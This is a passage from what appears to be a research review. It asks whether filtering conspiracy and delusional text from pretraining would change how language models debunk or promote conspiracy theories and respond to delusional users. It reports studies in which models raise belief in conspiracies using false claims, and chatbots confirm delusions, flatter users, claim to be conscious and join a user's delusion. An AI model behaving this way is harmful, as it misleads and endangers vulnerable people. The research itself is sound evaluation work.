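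Gemini also changed its approach when it had few facts to offer. In the Trump conversations, it relied less on evidence and reasoning than models did in debates about older theories. It asked more open questions, recommended credible sources more often and put more emphasis on how much was still unknown. In one reply, it distinguished a lack of full transparency from a deliberate cover-up. This approach would suit the invented post about the water company, because no model has read about those pipes, whatever its developer filtered. Any model could still ask the writer what the company could have said to ease the suspicion.

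Putting facts in the instructions isn't fully reliable, though. In the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. A filtered model might make similar mistakes, such as denying that a well-known theory exists or insisting that an unfamiliar event never happened.

Some believers are also well informed and bring up one piece of supposed evidence after another. A model trained on many rebuttals would probably respond to this better than one working from a short summary. Researchers could measure the difference by repeating the debunking experiment with a filtered and an unfiltered model, giving both the same facts.

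### Talking people into a theory

Models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A standard version of GPT-4o, whose instructions allowed it to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. A version without the usual safeguards had similar effects.

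The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points but hardly affected debunking, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts.

An instruction like this works only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Filtering might therefore backfire, because a model that had never read about chemtrails or the evidence against them might repeat a user's false claims even when told to be accurate. GPT-4o could still mislead people with accurate claims by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

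In the last experiment, the researchers tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the models had instructions to promote a theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

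GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people came away believing the theory less. A capable model can evidently resist such a request, though the other three did not. In the rewriting test, by contrast, an earlier OpenAI model had one of the highest compliance rates of the four in the table, and an earlier Claude model had the lowest. The two tests used different models and tasks, so a company's results on one test are a poor guide to its results on another.

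Participants' later responses were somewhat reassuring. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. In the fourth, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by at most 9. People seem more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately believe. However, participants did not publish anything, so these figures reflect stated intentions.

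### Why these tests cannot isolate pretraining data

Released models differ in size, post-training and safeguards as well as in pretraining data, and companies disclose little about any of these, so a model's behavior is not enough to determine what it was trained on. For example, GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories do not show that it was trained on fewer of them than Grok 4. Its pretraining data may have contained few conspiracy theories, or it may have contained many and OpenAI then trained the model to reject them.

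Several of these studies contain comparisons in which the pretraining data stayed the same and the behavior still changed:

| Same pretraining data | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Number of parameters | Affirmed theories in about 1% to 10% of continuations |
| Gemma 3 27B | Removal of safeguards | Agreed more with conspiratorial statements |
| GPT-4o | An instruction to be accurate | Raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9 |

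Each of these changes is large enough to hide the effect of a filter or be mistaken for it. A developer who filtered out conspiracy forums and then saw fewer conspiratorial answers could not attribute the drop to the filter if post-training had also changed.

The tests would still be useful in a controlled experiment. Researchers could train two models on the same open collection, one with the conspiratorial text removed, and give both the same post-training. They could then ask each model to distinguish conspiratorial excerpts from ordinary articles, rewrite the excerpts, and argue with believers. Because the collection is open, they could also search it for each theory a model produced. This would distinguish copied theories from invented ones far more reliably than the Google searches that Levy and colleagues had to use.

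## How released models respond to delusional users

Better recognition would help some models respond to delusional users, but it would probably do little for models that already recognize delusions and go along with them anyway. In several tests, models correctly rated a user's distress, or identified a delusion when asked, but still agreed with the delusion in their replies. Some newer models do much better, but the tests cannot show whether pretraining data is part of the reason.

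### What a good reply does

Clinicians who treat psychosis try to take a patient's distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this non-collusive empathy. A clinician asks about the belief and how it affects the patient, questions it only cautiously, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. Blunt contradiction can make the patient defensive, and agreement can strengthen the belief.

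Here is one possible reply to the white van post:

> That sounds frightening, and going without sleep since Tuesday would make anything harder to bear. I don't see a sign that the van has to do with you, and a streetlight and a phone can fail on the same night. Could someone stay with you this evening? I'd also like you to call a doctor today about the sleep.

If a user writes that someone is watching them from a van, a reply that told them to photograph the license plate might sound just as kind as one that didn't accept the belief, but it would treat the surveillance as real.

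Researchers disagree about how far a model should go in responding to a delusional user. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to people with psychosis (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*). The criteria count a reply as unsafe if it challenges the delusion, calls it a symptom, gives any advice except to seek professional help, or encourages the person to keep talking. The researchers reason that a challenge may send the person looking for more evidence, and that nobody has shown that models can advise such people safely.

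*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) instead counts challenging the delusion and offering other explanations as safe behavior. The reply above would do well by this standard but fail at least two of the seven criteria, because it questions the belief and suggests that someone stay the night. Both groups agree that a model should not endorse a delusion and should recommend professional help.

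### Matched conversations with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues tested whether a delusion changes how a model treats someone in distress. They collected 40 reports of people whose delusions had developed or grown during conversations with chatbots, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine details from these reports into 30 fictional users. Some of these users believe the chatbot is conscious, some that they have a deep relationship with it, and some that they have a divine mission. One is a 22-year-old barista who has stopped eating proper meals after a breakup. In the delusional version, she thinks she doesn't need food because the chatbot fills her up emotionally.

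A language model simulated these users in 16-turn conversations with six other models. The users began with small talk, grew more distressed, and in the last four turns hinted at harming themselves or others. Each user also had a matched conversation with the same course of distress but no delusion. There were 4,200 conversations in total, including versions with different prompts. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

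In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 at least partly confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. The rate was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B).

The researchers also counted interventions, meaning replies that directed the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support. When users hinted at harm, OLMo-3-7B intervened in 37.2% of turns without a delusion but only 8.3% of turns with one. The other two small models also intervened less when the user was delusional, but Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 intervened more.

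The small models recognized the distress. When the researchers asked the four open models to rate it before replying, the models rated it "moderate", the highest level available, in 94% to 100% of the final turns without a delusion and 88% to 99% of those with one. The delusional users' messages also contained at least as many words associated with suicide and depression as the other users' messages, so weaker signs of distress do not explain the gap. However, almost every rating was at the top of a short scale, so the test could not have revealed subtle differences in recognition.

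The models were much less consistent at recognizing delusions than at recognizing distress. When asked whether the user held delusional beliefs, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, for an F1 score of 0.33. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion. Qwen3-30B was the best of the four open models at this task, with an F1 score of 0.87, yet its replies were among the worst. Single messages can be hard to judge even for clinically trained people. Two such raters agreed only moderately with the researchers' intended labels for delusion (a kappa of 0.57).

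OLMo-3-7B might therefore respond better if it could recognize delusions, but recognizing them wasn't enough to make Qwen3-30B respond well. Similarly, Bates and colleagues found that models could analyze conspiratorial text but would also polish it on request.

### Prompts that helped

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to improve the four open models by making them do something before each reply. The table compares the results with those from a minimal prompt.

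| Before replying, the model | Confirmed the delusion | Intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the user's distress | No clear change | More often |
| Judged whether the user was delusional | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wrote a recommendation for how to reply | No clear change | No clear change |
| Judged whether the user was delusional, then wrote a recommendation | Less often | More often |
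| Summarized the conversation | Slightly more often, perhaps by chance | Less often |
| Read a general instruction to be careful | No clear change | More often |

Only the combination of judging the delusion and recommending a reply clearly reduced agreement with delusions, and even then models intervened less than in conversations without a delusion. Rating distress made models less likely to enable harm, but mostly when the user had no delusion. A summary may have done harm by making the model repeat the delusion.

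The researchers conclude that the models could give a safe reply but needed something to trigger it. The results fit that conclusion, but the simulated users reacted to each reply, so the conversations under different prompts diverged and no longer tested the models on identical messages.

The best prompt also relies on the model to judge whether the user is delusional. OLMo-3-7B would often misjudge this and then recommend an ordinary reply. If filtering made a model worse at recognizing delusions, it could make the prompt less effective, even if it did not change the model's replies without the prompt.

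### What "training data" means here

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the gap between the closed and open models may come from differences in their post-training preference data, in which people or models choose the better of two answers. To learn non-collusive empathy, a model may need examples in which the preferred answer comforts the user without endorsing the belief. General training against harmful answers may not include such examples, and training for warmth may counteract what they teach.

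This is a reasonable guess about post-training, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to filter conspiracy forums before pretraining. The researchers did not vary pretraining or post-training data. They point out that model size alone can't explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B still confirmed delusions far more often than the closed models did. But the companies' models also differ in many undisclosed ways.

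Closed models are not necessarily safer than open ones. *Lost in Delusion* tested only two closed models. On the real conversations in *DelusionEval*, the closed models Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions in 62% and 32% of replies, while the open model Qwen3.5-397B did so in about 20%.

Researchers could test the post-training explanation fairly easily by training an open model on replies that comfort users without agreeing with them, then repeating the matched conversations. Aquilina and colleagues offer their own conversations for such training.

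### Thirty days of growing suspicion

None of the fictional users in *Lost in Delusion* had a delusion of persecution, so the results may not apply to the writer of the white van post. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in late 2025 with a script much closer to that post. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day.

The user starts out tired from remote work and asks whether companies might be tracking his data. By day 10 he suspects that someone is targeting people like him. On day 18 he shows the immunity to evidence that characterizes conspiratorial thinking, asking whether other people's failure to acknowledge the manipulation might be evidence that it works. Over the last ten days he decides that the chatbot is secretly sending him signals, and he ends by asking whether it is his ally.

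Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from 1, where the model treats the message as a question about technology, to 4, where it consistently treats the problem as a clinical one. A rating of 3 means the model has begun to describe the user's thinking in clinical terms. The researchers also counted the days on which a model advised the user to cut back on or stop talking to it or to chatbots in general.

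| Model | First day with a rating of at least 3 | Days advising a step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

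The table leaves out three older Claude models, which first reached a rating of 3 between days 22 and 26.

The two GPT-5.1 models recognized the crisis and recommended other measures, but they never told the user to step away from the chatbot, and they kept presenting themselves as his helpers. This is a particular problem in this script because the chatbot has become part of the delusion. A user who believes the chatbot is his secret ally may take its continued support as confirmation, even if it also tells him he is unwell.

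Across all the replies, recommendations of professional help became much more frequent as recognition rose, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence that recognition leads to better responses than it appears, partly because raters counted recommending professional help as one of the signs of a 4 for recognition. The user's messages also grew more alarming each day, which would tend to raise both measures.

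Early recognition isn't always good. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already advising the user to disengage by day 3, when he had asked about tracking, noticed some suspiciously well-matched advertisements and slept badly. Sterna and colleagues call this premature, because the model had not first tried to explain the experiences or reduce his distress. Many people worry about advertisements and privacy without becoming ill, and a model that treats them as patients may lose their trust.

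The four models that never recognized the crisis continued to give technical explanations, though fewer as the days passed, and their replies became more supportive. They behaved roughly as one might expect of a model trained on plenty of technology journalism and no delusional text. But the lack of such text can't fully explain their behavior, because Claude Sonnet 4 missed the crisis for all 30 days, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted a clinical framing on day 6. Changes in post-training seem a likelier cause of this difference than new pretraining data, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

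Each model went through the script only once, and the scripted user never reacted to its replies. A real user might have argued with Claude Haiku 4.5 on day 3 or switched to another chatbot.

### Conversations from people who were harmed

*DelusionEval* used real conversations instead of scripts. Its 589 excerpts came from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm connected with their use of chatbots, and were selected because they showed behaviors such as endorsing a delusion. Newer models then replied to each of the user's messages. Each model saw the original conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, so a newer model's good reply could not change what the user said next.

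GPT-5.1 judged the responses for 16 behaviors. These are some of the results, as percentages of replies:

| Model | Endorsed the delusion | Gave positive affirmation | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 97.9% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 64.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 88.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 73.8% | 47.4% |
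| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 82.8% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 76.6% | 37.4% |

The researchers grouped four behaviors as delusional: endorsing the delusion, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience, misrepresenting its abilities, and talking about metaphysical themes. Their combined rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Metaphysical talk accounts for much of what remains, since GPT-5.4 still engaged in it in 41.1% of the relevant replies. Endorsement of the delusion itself fell far more.

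Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o scored 50.3% for the whole category, worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo's 32.3%. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no significant difference to its delusional behavior. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed few delusions (9.0%) but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the relevant replies.

These percentages do not show how often chatbots endorse delusions in everyday use, because the researchers chose bad conversations. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately with human labels, and the judge comes from the same company as GPT-5.4. The test may also make some models look safer than they are. GPT-4o endorsed delusions much less often in the test than the original chatbots had, even though it wrote most of the original replies. The selection of bad conversations explains part of this gap, but the original service may also have had memory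 or hidden instructions that made the replies worse.

### How a long conversation changes the reply

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 another 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This may be because the model had more bad replies to imitate. After the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same kind of behavior, every 100 extra messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points.

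Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history can also make a model safer. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious, and joined Lee in keeping a log of evidence. The researchers then gave five other models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by test messages from Lee. Human coders scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written them.

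GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without Lee's conversation history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even without the history. But GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 with part of the history, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Those two models treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini treated them as an established story.

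Claude often interrupted the story, admitted that "it" had helped build the story, and directed Lee to other people. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one in which he told them that he had been questioning reality in frightening ways and needed support. That letter could get him help even if he still held the belief.

Gemini 3 Pro's responses show that a model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Without any conversation history, it warned Lee that seeing patterns others miss is often a sign of an approaching crisis. With part of the history, it still urged him to keep taking his medication, but the reason it gave was so that he could continue cataloguing glitches in the simulation. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked the model to assess all of it, the model described its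 failures accurately.

Nicholls and colleagues suggest that clinical material in pretraining may not be enough on its own. They did not test this, because they had no inside knowledge of Gemini's pretraining data. Apart from two spot checks, each result rests on a single reply. The longer conversation history also contained more extreme beliefs, so length alone presumably does not explain its effect.

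### Missing recognition

Models may respond badly to delusional users because they don't recognize the delusions. OLMo-3-7B's results support this explanation, since it overlooked most delusional turns. The explanation also fits the four models that treated 30 days of growing paranoia as questions about technology. If it is right, filtering delusional text out of pretraining data could make models' replies worse.

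But a model that fails to recognize a crisis in conversation may still have the knowledge to recognize one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of those four models, yet Reese and colleagues found it the best of three judges of replies to psychosis. Each judge applied the seven criteria to four models' replies to 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions. Gemini's kappa with the agreed human answers was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi. All three were good at detecting whether a reply recommended professional help, but less good at detecting whether it embellished the delusion.

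*Lost in Delusion* used a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B as its judge, which was good at detecting when a reply confirmed a delusion. But the ordinary version of the model confirmed delusions in more than half of its own turns.

Judging a reply to a delusional user is easier than writing one, because the judge's instructions mention the delusion, while a chatbot gets no warning that its next user may be delusional. Filtering might make a model less likely to recognize a delusion unprompted but leave it able to answer explicit questions about delusions, just as Rathi and Radford's models could still tell medical text from other text. Tests that only have a model label text would miss the decline in unprompted recognition.

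### Learned agreeableness

During post-training, models also learn *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. This could explain why Qwen3-30B went along with delusions it could identify. Some newer models are safer, possibly because their developers now train them to disagree.

Flattery seems to matter less than accepting the user's premises. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 gave positive affirmation about as often as GPT-4 Turbo but endorsed far fewer delusions. Nicholls and colleagues found that praise was not consistently correlated with risk, and that some of the most harmful replies contained no praise but treated the simulation as real.

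Aquilina and colleagues also found that long runs of replies accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but slightly more in conversations without a delusion (0.26). They suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to change course later. The correlation in delusional conversations would also be expected if some models were more compliant than others from the start.

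If agreeableness is the main cause of models' poor replies to delusional users, removing delusional posts from pretraining data would have little effect on those replies. The remedy would be better post-training, or a method such as the activation steering of Lu and colleagues. Filtering could still matter indirectly if it also removed forum replies that treat delusional posters kindly, because those replies show the behavior that post-training has to teach.

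### Long context

A model also adapts to the current conversation, and a pretraining filter can't remove what the user writes there. By the end of Lee's 116 turns, any model had about 30,000 tokens of delusional conversation in its context. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use information from a prompt, so a model filtered for delusional text could probably still pick up Lee's vocabulary of nodes and glitches.

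A model trained on filtered data might drift into delusional text more slowly, because it would have had little practice at continuing such text. DeepMind's filtered models likewise gave lower probability to toxic text. But the safer models in the experiment did well because they treated the same conversation history as a sign of illness. If filtering weakened a model's ability to recognize illness, a long conversation could become more dangerous. Both effects are plausible, and the existing tests can't show which would be larger.

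Some models also seem to treat delusional users as if they were writing fiction. Grok's reasoning sometimes noted that Lee appeared to be roleplaying, but its replies never asked him whether he was. Qwen3.5-397B justified some of its replies as creative writing. In the study by Reese and colleagues, someone said green shadows were trying to kill them, and Llama 3.1 405B advised building a protective barrier.

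Filtering forums could strengthen this tendency because thrillers, horror stories and science fiction would remain in the training data. A model trained on few real posts like the one about the white van might associate such sentences mainly with novels, and in thrillers the character who notices the van is usually right.

### A test with filtered models

None of these studies varies pretraining data, because the researchers tested models that companies had already trained. Most used the models through the companies' services, which let them change the prompt and the conversation but not the training. Training new models would have cost far more, and many of the researchers are psychologists and psychiatrists who were studying other questions.

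Researchers could run a controlled comparison, though, by putting a filtered and an unfiltered model through the matched conversations in *Lost in Delusion*. OLMo-3-7B can hold these conversations, and Tice and colleagues have pretrained several models of about that size. The comparison would need to measure unprompted replies as well as labels, and to include users with persecutory fears.

However, a model of this size may be a poor subject for testing a filter. OLMo-3-7B already missed four in five delusional turns, so filtering would have little recognition to reduce, and a null result could be misleading. It would make sense to first improve the post-training until the unfiltered model recognizes most delusions and answers them reasonably well.
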